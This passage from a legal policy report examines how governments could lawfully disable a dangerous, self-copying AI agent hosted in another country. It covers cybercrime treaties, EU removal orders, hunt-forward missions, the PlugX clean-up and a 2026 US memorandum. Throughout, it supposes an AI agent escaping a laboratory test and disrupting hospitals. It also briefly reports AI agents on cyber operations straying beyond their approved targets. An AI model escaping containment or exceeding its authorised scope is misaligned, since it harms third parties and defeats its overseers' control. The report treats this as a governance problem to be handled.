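Article 32 does not forbid a takedown either, since the Convention's explanatory report describes situations beyond Article 32 as "neither authorised, nor precluded". The 2012 report raised but did not answer the question of whether it matters if police delete data or disable a system abroad instead of copying data. The general rule on enforcement jurisdiction therefore applies, and State A needs State B's own permission.

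The legal result can therefore depend, oddly, on who types the command. Suppose the online shop is in State A and rents its server in State B. Its owner can log in from home and delete the agent. If the owner instead gives the password to a detective who types the same command, the deletion becomes an official act with effects in State B. State A might argue that the detective was only helping the owner, but it would be safer for the owner to type the command.

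Article 32 also applies only to specific criminal investigations and proceedings. The Convention's offences of illegal access and interference require intent, and an agent may escape from a test without anyone intending it. State A could usually open an investigation before it knew whether anyone had intended the escape. But if it became clear that nobody had committed a crime, State A could no longer use Article 32 to collect data merely because the agent was still dangerous.

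National practice on deletion is inconsistent. Belgian law allows an investigating judge to extend a computer search to other machines, but if the data turns out to be abroad, the authorities may only copy it. The 2012 report's account of Portuguese law suggests that once the right person has authorised access to a system abroad, the authorities may seize data there, which can include blocking or irreversibly removing it.

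In the Descartes case, an investigation into child abuse images, Dutch police searched hidden servers that they knew were abroad and believed were probably in the United States. They copied the images, destroyed the originals and blocked further access. A Dutch judge had agreed beforehand, and the police shared the copies with American authorities. The Council of Europe nevertheless said the operation risked breaching another country's sovereignty. Few governments would want to defend those images, so the case is weak evidence of how a host state would react to the deletion of an AI agent on a server that also runs a ministry's systems.

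### Objections to private consent

Russia helped negotiate the Convention but never signed it, mainly because of Article 32(b). According to OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals*, the Russian official Andrey Krutskikh and the academic Anatoly Streltsov argued in 2014 that the Convention violates state sovereignty by permitting cross-border investigations. In July 2024, during negotiations on a UN cybercrime treaty, the Russian delegation (2024) called Article 32(b) "infamous" and noted that the UN draft left it out. The delegation also objected to an article of the draft that might let one state access data in another while bypassing the host's "competent agencies and regulators".

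Other governments have similar concerns. EU Cyber Direct lists Article 32(b) among India's main objections to the Convention, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) reports that some former colonies thought the treaty was not sensitive enough to sovereignty. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee also criticized Article 32 in February 2014, calling it "a major exception to the principle of territoriality" and warning that it could lead to "unfettered remote access" by foreign police.

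The Council of Europe's *Transborder access to data and jurisdiction* (2014) records the parties' reply that the Convention is a criminal law treaty for specified investigations and specified data, not for national security or mass surveillance. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the parties' committee, wrote in Just Security in October 2025 that Russia began campaigning against Article 32 in 2004, although G8 ministers had agreed on the provision in Moscow in 1999. He attributes Russia's refusal to join to its wish for state control over information and its lack of interest in effective cooperation.

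Russia's suspicion may stem partly from the FBI's remote copying of data from Chelyabinsk in 2000. According to the 2012 report, the Convention did not yet exist, and the two Russian suspects, Gorshkov and Ivanov, had not consented voluntarily. The case is therefore not an example of Article 32(b) in use, although people often cite it as one.

Russia's objection is weak as a legal argument against the parties. Russia is right that a private person cannot give up a state's rights, but Article 32(b) doesn't assume otherwise, because each party gave up part of its own right to exclude foreign police. Russia is not a party, so it gave up none of its rights. The objection is stronger as a reason not to join, because a party may never learn that foreign police have read data on its territory and so cannot check whether the consent was genuine.

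Those concerns have kept the parties from expanding Article 32. In 2014 the committee's working group thought a protocol on wider access was needed but found too little agreement to start work, partly because reports of mass surveillance had damaged trust in governments. It also observed that some ministries oppose foreign access to data at home while ignoring or tolerating their own authorities' access to data abroad. The Second Additional Protocol of 2022 added new ways to obtain evidence but did not address wider access under Article 32. Since the parties could not agree to let foreign police read more data under that article, they are unlikely to let a private person authorise foreign police to destroy it.

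### When a provider shuts down its own customer

A provider does not need Article 32 to suspend a customer under its own contract, because no foreign official obtains data or enters the machine. The data centre company may therefore be free to stop a program even if it has no right to show State A the customer files that the program is using. If stopping the program also interrupts State D's ministry, the company may owe the ministry damages, but it has not violated State D's sovereignty.

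This changes if the company's act counts as an act of State A. Under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, a private person's conduct counts as a state's if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Law Commission mainly had in mind private "auxiliaries" whom officials recruit or instigate to supplement their own work. No formal contract is needed, but the instructions must relate to the act that the other state complains about.

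Suppose State A tells the company that an agent on its server 14 is attacking hospitals, and provides evidence. The company checks its logs and suspends the customer. This is the company's own decision, and probably still is if State A also asks it to consider suspending the account, provided that the company can realistically refuse and makes its own assessment.

But if State A sends the company a script, tells its engineers when to run it and stays on the line to direct each step, the engineers are doing State A's work. State B could then treat the shutdown as an operation by State A on State B's territory. The same would apply to the online shop's owner if the detective dictated every command.

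Threats are harder to classify. If State A says it will exclude the company from government contracts unless the server is offline within an hour, the company still has a choice, but a very limited one. Pressure alone does not prove that State A controls the shutdown, but a demand that specifies the server, the method and the deadline looks more like an instruction than a request.

A compulsory order is an even clearer instruction, yet a state generally does not need the host state's consent to give orders to companies within its own jurisdiction. One way to reconcile these positions is to treat attribution as only half of State B's claim. State B must also show that the act violated its rights, but the company merely used a power it already had over its own service. State B could answer that the Lotus ban on official acts abroad also covers acts carried out through a company. That answer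 is more convincing if State A makes the company do something its contract does not allow, such as deleting the customer's files.

State A can also become responsible afterwards. Under Article 11, private conduct becomes a state's own if the state acknowledges and adopts it. The Commission discusses the capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960 by a group that Israel described as volunteers. It suggests that where it is unclear who directed such a group, the state's later adoption of its conduct could settle the matter. Approval alone is not enough. If State A's interior minister says, "We welcome the company's decision", the shutdown remains private conduct. If the minister instead says, "We took the agent down last night", the statement could be used against State A, even if it had only emailed the company.

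## Emergency channels and cross-border orders between governments

If nobody with authority over the data will consent to disclose it, State A has to go through State B's government. If both states are parties to the Budapest Convention, State A at least knows whom to contact, because Article 35 requires each of the 82 parties to designate a point of contact available 24/7. This network covers about two-fifths of the world's states.

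The contact point gives technical advice and legal information, preserves data, collects evidence and helps to locate suspects. If its country's law does not let it do some of these things, it must help get them done through other offices. The Convention sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the contact point to have any power of its own, only the ability to coordinate quickly with the authorities that handle legal assistance.

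Preservation is the most useful service in the first minutes. State B has the company keep specified data for at least 60 days while State A prepares a formal request for it. State B can refuse only if it considers the offence political or thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. For some offences outside the Convention, it may also require that the conduct be a crime under its own law. But preserving an agent's data doesn't stop the agent, because the company could comply by copying the files and logs and leaving the program running.

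### The Second Additional Protocol

To get the preserved data, State A needs mutual legal assistance, which is slow. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) was meant to speed it up, but even its "expedited" procedure for traffic data gives State B 45 days to serve an order on the company, which then has up to 45 more days to comply. The Protocol therefore has separate rules for emergencies.

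It defines an emergency as a situation with a "significant and imminent risk" to the life or safety of any natural person. An agent interfering with a hospital's ventilators clearly meets this definition, but one emptying bank accounts usually does not, however large the sums. The definition fits a self-copying agent badly, because State A may not know what the agent will do until it has spread. A government that waits for evidence of danger to a particular hospital may have to deal with hundreds of copies instead of one.

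In an emergency, State A can use two procedures. Under Article 9, its contact point asks State B's contact point to quickly obtain stored data from a service provider, without a request for mutual assistance. Under Article 10, State A requests mutual assistance "on a rapidly expedited basis". The Article 10 procedure is slower but covers more, since mutual assistance can include a search or seizure.

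Article 12 lets two or more parties set up a joint investigation team. State B's members can then ask their own police to carry out a measure in State B without a formal request from State A. The agreement that creates the team can also set terms for State A's officers to take part in investigative work in State B. If State A learns something through the team that would help prevent an emergency, it may use that information without asking first, but must normally tell State B promptly.

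The Protocol is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and Serbia and Japan provided the first two in 2023, according to eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. The Council of Europe's status page, *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, adds Hungary in February 2026 and Costa Rica on 15 April, and it still showed four ratifications from 52 signatories on 19 November 2026. Even if a fifth state ratified before the end of December, the Protocol would not take effect until 1 April 2027, and it would bind only those five states. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed but not ratified it.

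### One request from State A to State B

Suppose the Protocol is in force for States A and B, and the agent in State B's data centre has begun disrupting ventilators in a hospital in State A. The request might go as follows, with invented times because the treaties set no emergency deadlines in hours.

1. At 1.00 a.m. State A's contact point asks State B's to have the server's data preserved. It names the offence, summarises the facts, identifies the data and the machine, and explains why preservation is necessary. It also confirms that a formal request will follow.
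2. At 1.20 State A asks under Article 9 for the network logs and the customer's details. It now has to give enough facts to show that there is an emergency, and explain how the data relates to it. State B must accept an electronic request and may accept a spoken one.
3. At 2.00 State B agrees, on condition that State A uses the logs only for this investigation. State A accepts, which makes the condition binding. State B's authorities get the logs from the company and pass them on.
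4. At 2.30, after the logs confirm that the agent is running on the machine, State A asks under Article 10 for a search and seizure. State B may ask for more information. It has to respond rapidly only once it is satisfied that there is an emergency and that the request meets the other requirements for mutual assistance.
5. At 4.00 State B's police, with any warrant their law requires, take the server off the network and secure its contents.

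Countries have chosen different recipients for the request in step 4, so State A must know where to send it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* records that Hungary wants such requests to go to a cooperation centre at its national police headquarters, with a copy to the prosecutor general. Costa Rica also accepts them at its 24/7 contact point, with a copy to its central authority. Article 10 requires countries to have someone on duty at all hours who can respond.

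Only State B's officers carry out step 5, the only step that stops the agent, and they may refuse. Disconnecting the server would interrupt the work of State D's ministry, and State B could decide that a quarrel with State D would harm its own essential interests. It should then consider whether it can grant part of the request, for instance by seizing the server after the ministry has moved its programs elsewhere.

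### Evidence is not permission

These procedures do not entitle State A's specialists to access or alter the server. The Protocol defines a competent authority as one that national law empowers to carry out the Protocol's measures for the "collection or production of evidence" in specific criminal investigations. So if State B's contact point says "We accept your request" at 2.00, State A has permission only to receive logs.

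A joint investigation team comes closer, because State A's officers may already be in the data centre with State B's agreement. But they are there to investigate. If the two governments also want them to disconnect machines, they should include that in the agreement, and someone with authority over foreign operations in State B should approve it.

A host state can still stop an agent while gathering evidence, because seizing the server takes the agent offline. But State B's duty to help depends on a criminal investigation. Suppose State B's police have copied everything they need and want to reconnect the server for the ministry's sake. State A may think the agent is still dangerous, but it would have a hard time arguing that a treaty about evidence requires State B to keep the server off.

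The network is still useful for obtaining consent to a takedown. The Protocol does not restrict cooperation under other agreements or practices, so State A can use the same phone call to ask separately for consent for its own specialists to isolate the server. State B's contact point can pass that request to the foreign ministry. State A should send the two requests in separate messages so that nobody mistakes an answer to one for an answer to the other.

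### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The Budapest network has no contact points in Russia or China, which have not joined the Budapest Convention. Both have signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, as have Iran, North Korea, the United Kingdom and France. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026, but the United States had not. The treaty had only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists them as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Meduza reported that Russia's government planned to submit the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

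The United Nations convention (2025) uses the same definition of an emergency as the Protocol and creates a 24/7 network much like the Budapest one. The new network's tasks expressly include providing data "to avert an emergency", which under the Budapest system depends on a protocol that only four states have ratified.

For a takedown, the rules on confiscation may matter more. State A can ask State B to seize equipment used in an offence under the convention so that a court can later confiscate it. State B must then take measures to find and seize it, as far as its own law allows. If the agent's operator owned the server, this would be a direct way to get it switched off. In the invented case, the server belongs to a company that has done nothing wrong, and the convention protects the rights of third parties acting in good faith. State A might argue that it can seize the agent itself, because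 the convention's definition of property includes intangible assets. This reading is plausible, but State B could reasonably reply that the drafters were thinking of things like cryptocurrency.

State A can also suggest a deadline and give reasons for it. State B must take "as full account as possible" of the deadline when carrying out the request, but is not required to meet it.

The convention's one rule on taking material down requires each party, within the limits of its own law, to take effective steps to ensure compliance with requests to remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The rule appears in an article on helping victims and does not extend to dangerous programs. Under Article 5, nothing in the convention entitles a party to perform functions on another state's territory that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities, so State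 A cannot rely on the convention to act alone in State B.

State B can refuse to help if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. If State A considers the refusal unjustified, the convention provides for arbitration and then the International Court of Justice, but it lets each party opt out, and all three states that have ratified it have opted out. Vietnam also declared that it would carry out the convention on the basis of cooperation agreements with other states and the principle of reciprocity, so joining the convention may not be enough to get Vietnam's help.

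Governments are already proposing a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content", and would add powers for electronic surveillance and online undercover work. The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want proof that existing law leaves a gap before they agree to new offences.

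Propp reports that a UN meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate such a protocol. Adoption is unlikely soon, because the convention must have 60 parties before their conference can consider adopting one. The Chinese and Russian proposals, as Anjum and Abdalla describe them, would define more crimes and add ways to investigate them. Neither proposal would help State A's specialists switch off a server in State B.

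### EU orders that bind providers in another member state

Two European Union regulations let an authority in one member state send an order directly to a provider in another, and the provider must obey without waiting for its own government to approve the order.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784*, on terrorist content online, covers material such as incitement to attacks and instructions for making explosives, and has applied since June 2022. The e-evidence regulation (2023/1543), in which Denmark does not take part, covers data that investigators need for criminal cases and has applied since 18 August 2026.

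| | Terrorist content regulation | E-evidence regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must do | Remove or block content in every member state | Hand over data |
| Deadline | One hour | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency |
| Which state can object | The one where the provider has its main establishment or legal representative | The one where the provider has its designated establishment or legal representative |
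| Time to object | 72 hours | Ten days, or 96 hours in an emergency |
| Effect of a valid objection | The order lapses and the provider restores the content | In an emergency, the ordering authority deletes data it has already received or restricts its use |

Except in a justified emergency, an authority that has never sent a provider a removal order must explain the procedure to it at least 12 hours in advance, according to the text on EU Monitor. The issuing authority sends a copy of each cross-border order to the authority in the provider's home state, which can review the order within 72 hours of receiving the copy. The provider, or the user who posted the content, can also request a review within 48 hours, and the home-state authority then has 72 hours to decide. It can overturn the order only if the order seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. eucrim's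 *Rules on Removing Terrorist Content Online Now Applicable* calls this "limited scrutiny".

Under the e-evidence regulation, State A does not have to notify the provider's home state if it only wants to know who rented a server. It generally must notify the home state if it wants the contents of files or most traffic data, unless the offence and the suspect are both closely connected with State A. That notice normally suspends the provider's duty to hand over the data until the home state has had time to object. In an emergency it doesn't, so State A may receive the data after eight hours and the objection three days later.

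The regulation also defines an emergency more broadly than the Protocol does. Its definition includes a threat to critical infrastructure whose failure would endanger people, for instance by seriously harming basic supplies or the core functions of the state. An agent shutting down a power grid would qualify, even if State A could not yet identify a particular patient or hospital at risk.

Neither regulation gives a special role to the state where the servers are located. If States A, B and C were all EU members, State A would send its order to the company in State C, and only State C could object. State B might never hear about it. That is tolerable when the company is removing a video or sending a file, but it would be harder for State B to accept if the company were disconnecting machines that State B's hospitals also used.

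### How often authorities use these orders

Member states issued 349 removal orders between June 2022 and the end of 2023, fewer than 20 a month across the Union, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online* (2024). Germany's federal police issued 245 in 2025, about half as many as the year before, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). Of these, 203 went to providers outside Germany, so cross-border orders are the norm. Providers failed to carry out about two of the 245 orders (0.8 per cent). Irish police issued their first order in 2025, and the content was removed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

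The German figure is impressive, but it measures compliance by companies, not agreement by governments. The task is also easy, since a provider can delete a post in seconds without affecting other customers. A data centre company might need more than an hour just to find out which of its machines an agent was using. The e-evidence regulation is too new for annual figures, and the first should come in 2027.

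Some of the criticism of the one-hour rule would also apply to takedowns. A company with one hour to comply and the threat of a fine has little reason to question an order. When the Commission first proposed the regulation, the EU's rights agency, FRA, warned of risks to fundamental rights and suggested more safeguards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026), the Commission said in February 2026 that it would complete its evaluation of the regulation.

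### Why these orders work inside the EU

The member states consented to these orders in advance, as a group rather than one by one, when they joined the EU and accepted that a majority of governments, together with the European Parliament, could pass laws in certain fields that bind all of them. This partly explains why the e-evidence regulation moved faster than the Protocol. The EU adopted the regulation in 2023, and three years later it began to apply in 26 countries on the same day. The Protocol opened for signature in 2022 and still needs a fifth state to ratify it.

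The provider's own state also enforces the orders. Under the terrorist content regulation, a company that persistently ignores them risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Direct orders under the Protocol lack this enforcement. Article 7 lets State A send an order for a customer's details directly to a provider in State B, but if the provider does not answer within 30 days or any longer period State A has set, State A has to go through State B's government. State B may also opt out of Article 7, require notice of every order, as Hungary and Costa Rica do, or in some cases tell the provider not to answer.

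Shared courts and rights make the lack of prior approval easier to accept. Providers and users can challenge a removal order in the courts of the state that issued it, as *Regulating online terrorist content* explains. Those courts apply the same Charter of Fundamental Rights as the courts in the provider's state, and can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. If a member state abuses its power to send orders, the Commission can take that state to the Court of Justice.

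Mistaken removals are also fairly easy to correct. The European Union's *Removal Order* (2026), the official form for these orders, requires the provider to keep removed content for six months so that it can be restored if a court or authority overturns the order. A later review would work equally well if State A had only isolated a server, except that it could not undo the outage. It would be almost useless if State A had deleted the agent's weights.

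Disclosed data is harder to recover. If State C objects after 90 hours, State A's police have already read the files, and State C has to trust them to delete every copy. EU governments mostly trust one another that far, but not unconditionally. In European arrest warrant cases, the Court of Justice has let national courts refuse to surrender people who faced a real risk of inhuman prison conditions or an unfair trial in the other member state.

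### What would be missing between rivals

Rival states could copy the deadlines from these regulations into a treaty, but they would find it much harder to agree on what orders may be used for. If Russia could send one-hour orders to a provider in Estonia, it might use them against websites that it considers extremist. An order against a dangerous AI agent sounds less political, but a government could claim that a competitor's trading system or a rival army's software was such an agent. Even if the host state rejected the claim within 72 hours, the system could be offline until then.

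State B would also need a reason to obey. No common court could fine it for shielding a provider, and the UN convention's first three parties have all declined its optional system for settling disputes. State A could threaten to stop cooperating, but that would work only if State B expected to need State A's help.

A more basic difficulty is that, to show a rival that there is an emergency, State A has to explain what it knows about the agent and where the agent is running. If State B's intelligence service launched the agent, the service would learn from the request that it should move the agent elsewhere. State A may therefore prefer to say very little, and State B could then truthfully answer that it hasn't seen enough evidence to act.

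Under the UN convention, State B would have to consult State A before refusing on most grounds, and give reasons for any refusal. This would give State A a dated record of its request and State B's answer, but it would not stop the agent.

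## Invited operations on foreign networks

Under the cybercrime treaties, only State B's own officers can stop the agent. But dozens of governments have invited American military teams to search their networks for intruders, and ten let a server in France delete malware from machines on their territory.

### How a hunt-forward operation works

The US military's Cyber Command calls its invited searches of foreign networks hunt-forward operations. The teams look for intruders that security software has missed, which is known as threat hunting. They learn what normal activity on a network looks like and then investigate anything unusual. In *米国サイバー軍の「ハントフォワード作戦（Hunt Forward Operations）」（2018年～2025年）*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Seto (2025) uses public records to piece together how the missions work.

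The host government requests the mission or agrees to it. The United States chooses hosts partly for what it can learn there, and favours countries that Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean hackers have attacked. Its missions in Latin America, for example, were partly meant to gather information on Chinese hacking groups.

The host decides which networks the invited team may search. Lithuania chose its main defence systems and its foreign ministry's network in 2022, and the mission in Albania covered "networks of Albania's choice". The first 50 deployments, up to September 2023, covered only a little over 75 networks in total.

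Americans and local staff work as one team, usually for about three months. The American side needs at least nine people, including specialists in individual computers and in network traffic, and brings equipment small enough for carry-on luggage. Working side by side lets the host see what the Americans are doing, which is a useful safeguard because scanning can disrupt a network or set off its security tools.

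The team collects malware and evidence of the intruders' methods, and Cyber Command shares some of this with other American agencies, companies and allies. The two governments agree on how to handle the data, but hosts still worry that the Americans will send sensitive files home, leave hidden sensors behind or use what they learn in a later attack.

**Removal.** The host's own staff probably remove the intruder in most cases. An American specification for the teams' equipment lists 15 hunting tasks, none of which is removal. The last task is to identify methods the network's defenders could use to "deter, disrupt, and defeat" the intruder. This division of work may not be strict, since American staff also helped limit damage during trial missions in 2018.

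The United States names a host country only if that country agrees. By October 2025 it had named nine of about 30 hosts, eight of them in Europe. Malware found on a mission can be published without naming the host. After the SolarWinds breach, a Russian espionage campaign, was discovered in 2020, a U.S. team found some of the hackers' malware in a European country. Cyber Command published samples in April 2021 but did not name the country.

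Suppose State B has invited State A to hunt on its health ministry's network, and the joint team finds that the agent there is taking commands from the data centre across town. The team can record the address, and State B's staff can disconnect the ministry's infected machines. State A's specialists can't follow the connection into the data centre, because the invitation doesn't cover that network. But they are sitting next to State B's officials, so they can ask for permission immediately.

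### The record so far

Cyber Command carried out five deployments to three countries in 2018, 11 to nine countries in 2020, and 22 to 17 countries in 2023. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), its commander reported to a Senate committee more than two dozen missions in 2025 and over a hundred in recent years, in more than 30 countries.

Cyber Command has carried out an average of about three missions per host country. Seto infers that it prefers to return to countries it knows, where officials already trust it and its staff understand the networks. Repeat invitations also suggest that the hosts found the earlier missions worthwhile.

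The permission can be limited, as it was in Estonia, where a joint team searched the networks of the Estonian Defence Forces from 23 September to 6 November 2020. The largest known mission began in Ukraine in December 2021, when about 40 Americans arrived, compared with around ten on earlier missions. They worked with Ukrainian staff to search the networks of government bodies and civilian infrastructure. The Americans left when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, but continued to help remotely from neighbouring countries.

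Permission to work beside local staff in Kyiv does not obviously cover remote access from another country, where the host can't watch what the foreign team is doing. If the host might want the team to continue remotely after an evacuation, it should authorize remote access in the original invitation.

Hunt-forward operations have limits as a model for emergencies. A team has to learn how a network is laid out before it can recognise anything unusual, and a host without a good inventory of its machines has to compile one first. Cyber Command also seems able to staff only twenty-odd missions a year. Seto warns against treating the missions as a "silver bullet" for a crisis in East Asia, because the mission in Ukraine built on years of cooperation.

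It is also hard to tell how often the missions fail. Cyber Command measures its success by the malware samples it has shared, the networks it has helped protect and the praise it has received from hosts. None of these shows how often a team missed an intruder. Seto thinks the Ukrainian mission in particular has become something of a "success myth".

Some allies have been reluctant to invite American teams. Seto cites reports that French and Japanese defence officials were wary of letting the teams see the structure and weaknesses of their networks. As of October 2025, the United States had acknowledged missions in the Indo-Pacific but had not officially named any host there.

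If State A first proposes a hunt after the agent has started copying itself, the hunt will probably come too late. But if State A's specialists have already visited State B three times, they may know both the network and the official who can approve a takedown.

### Permission to hunt and permission to attack

A government can also use what its team learns on a defensive mission to plan an attack. In *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning*, published in 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, Tacita McCoy-Parkhill argues that the United Kingdom, which has already conducted a few of these missions, should use them to support offensive operations. Planners would join the hunting teams and prepare options for attacks, but would need separate approval to carry them out.

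McCoy-Parkhill warns that a host's willingness to accept a limited defensive search does not mean that its networks may serve "overtly or covertly, as staging grounds for offensive cyber operations". The paper therefore proposes a "host-nation consent framework", in which the UK would set out its position on three matters and then negotiate with each host:

- which data from the hunt it may use to plan offensive operations;
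- whether it may use systems in the host's territory as "pivot points", meaning machines through which it reaches a target elsewhere;
- how and when it will inform the host about offensive operations that result from the joint work.

The warning is legally correct, because consent covers only what the host agreed to. The framework would also make it harder for either government to claim later that it had misunderstood. But the third item is too weak if the operation would use the host's own network, because the UK would then need the host's consent and could not simply inform it.

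A host that agrees to serve as a staging ground could also be responsible for what follows. Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act can be responsible for that help. McCoy-Parkhill notes that the infrastructure a team finds may belong to hacked third parties rather than the attacker, so the target could be an innocent company's server in a fifth country, and the UK would need that country's consent too.

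The proposal might also make invitations harder to get. A government that already fears visiting teams will study its weaknesses has little reason to invite one that includes attack planners. McCoy-Parkhill would limit the missions to a few partners with whom the UK can build deep trust. That seems sensible, but a self-copying agent could spread beyond those partners' networks.

### The PlugX clean-up

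The removal of PlugX malware in 2024 and early 2025 is a rare case in which many governments had to decide whether to allow the same takedown. PlugX gives hackers remote control of a computer, and groups linked to China have used it since at least 2008. One version spread around the world by copying itself onto USB sticks. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the internet address of a server that this version contacted for instructions.

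Sekoia researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024) reported in *Unplugging PlugX* that 90,000 to 100,000 addresses contacted the server each day, and about 2.5 million over six months. They also found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which Sekoia could trigger by sending the same short reply to every infected machine that contacted the server. A second method could also clean a USB stick, but only if it was plugged in, and it would move and delete files on the stick.

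Sekoia could have sent the deletion command worldwide without asking anyone. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Sekoia left the decision to national authorities because of the legal problems. Sekoia called this "sovereign disinfection". French judicial authorities launched the operation on 18 July 2024, and Sekoia offered the method to other countries through Europol, the EU's police agency.

Each participating country could log in to a portal, see which addresses on its territory were infected, and select the networks it wanted to clean. When a machine on one of those networks next contacted the server, the server sent it the command. The operation mostly used the simpler method, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Sekoia had appealed publicly for countries to take part, so there is no fixed number of states that it asked.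 The response was as follows:

| Stage | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Infected machines contacted Sekoia's server | More than 170 |
| The country requested data on its infected networks | 34 |
| The country expressed interest in removal | 22 |
| A legal framework was in place and removal went ahead | 10 |

The other 12 interested countries did not necessarily have laws against removal. Some may have run out of time or lost interest.

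For the ten countries, the server sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses. That address count is roughly 6 per cent of the number of addresses that contacted the server on a typical day, although several machines can share an address. Sekoia explained that the countries requesting removal were not the most infected, and that some had selected only certain networks. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* reported that around 15 countries accounted for more than 80 per cent of infections, so requests from a few more governments could have made a large difference.

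American authorities used court warrants for their part of the operation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI first tested the commands and confirmed that they did not collect the contents of infected computers or disrupt their legitimate functions. It obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. This figure may overlap with Sekoia's count of addresses, so adding the two could count some infections twice.

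A host state can consent to a foreign operation, but its law may still protect the people whose computers the operation changes. The warrants dealt with this problem. Most owners of infected machines did not know about the malware, so they could hardly have asked for its removal. The FBI arranged for internet providers to notify the American owners.

The PlugX arrangement allowed unusually precise consent, because each government could know exactly what the command did and choose where to allow it. But fewer than half of the governments that had shown interest went through with it, far below the 90 per cent chance of agreement assumed earlier for State A's 12 hosts. The comparison is rough, because PlugX was not an emergency and a government facing one might agree more readily.

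PlugX was also much easier to remove than a self-copying agent would be. The version Sekoia dealt with was several years old, and Sekoia controlled the server that the malware contacted for instructions, so waiting for governments to decide did relatively little harm.

### The US memorandum of August 2026

The United States has since created a programme for disrupting foreign cybercriminals that does not expressly require the host state's consent. President Trump signed the memorandum establishing it on 12 August 2026. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows vetted American companies to secretly enter the criminals' systems and disrupt or destroy them under government supervision.

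Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), stresses that companies may not "hack back" on their own initiative.

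The memorandum's public text never mentions the consent of the state hosting the targeted servers. It requires the programme to comply with the United States' "international obligations", and the operating procedures must ensure that any activity affecting those obligations receives "any necessary authorization, judicial or otherwise" before the directors approve it. The necessary authorization could include the host state's permission, but only if American officials decide that international law requires it. They might decide that it does not, since Washington's position on sovereignty in cyberspace is unclear.

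The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), promises compliance with "applicable international agreements", which is narrower than the memorandum's wording. Read literally, the phrase would leave out customary law, the main source of the ban on police operations abroad. This is probably loose drafting, and the memorandum's wording should prevail.

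The procedures must also coordinate operations among American agencies, including the State Department. American diplomats could then point out that a host government would object, or suggest asking it first. But this coordination does not itself involve asking the host. A classified annex sets further rules for the process, and those rules may cover consent.

The United States remains responsible for operations it carries out through companies. The memorandum requires them to act "exclusively" on the government's behalf and under its supervision, so their actions count as American conduct under Article 8 of the ILC Articles. If an American company disabled a server in State B, State B could complain as if the FBI had done it. The company's contract with the US government would not replace State B's permission.

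The lack of a clear rule on consent is more serious because an operation could hit the wrong machine. A company that discovers it has exceeded its approval must stop and notify the government. The memorandum's examples of such mistakes are targeting an American, a system in the United States or a system under an American's control. Hitting a hospital's server in State B would also exceed most approvals, but the public text doesn't require anyone to tell State B.

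AI could make such mistakes more likely. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not exclude operations by AI agents, and recommends testing the agents on simulated networks and giving operators a way to shut them down. An agent on an approved operation could stray, as OpenAI's models did in July, and move from a criminal's server into a third state before its supervisors noticed.

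CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether the programme succeeds. The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to establish operating procedures. Those procedures could require the directors to ask the host state before each operation, or to record why they did not.

If State A had a programme like the American one, it might be able to use it against a criminal gang that deliberately released the agent. Using the programme against an agent that escaped from a laboratory test would be harder, because the American programme covers only foreign groups that commit cybercrime.

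## Standing permission at sea and at land borders

The U.S. government has avoided a clear position on whether its officials need a host state's permission to enter a foreign server. It has long accepted that they need permission to board most foreign ships, and it has agreed with other governments on ways to get that permission quickly or in advance.

A ship outside any state's coastal waters is under the authority of its flag state, the state where it is registered. In the Lotus judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice likened such a ship to the flag state's territory. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the law of the sea lets a warship board a foreign ship without permission in only five circumstances, which include suspected piracy and slave trading but not drug smuggling.

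The ship is like the server in State B in two ways. One state can keep other states' officials out, and another state may need to act within hours, before the crew can throw the cargo overboard or reach a friendly port.

### Asking each time

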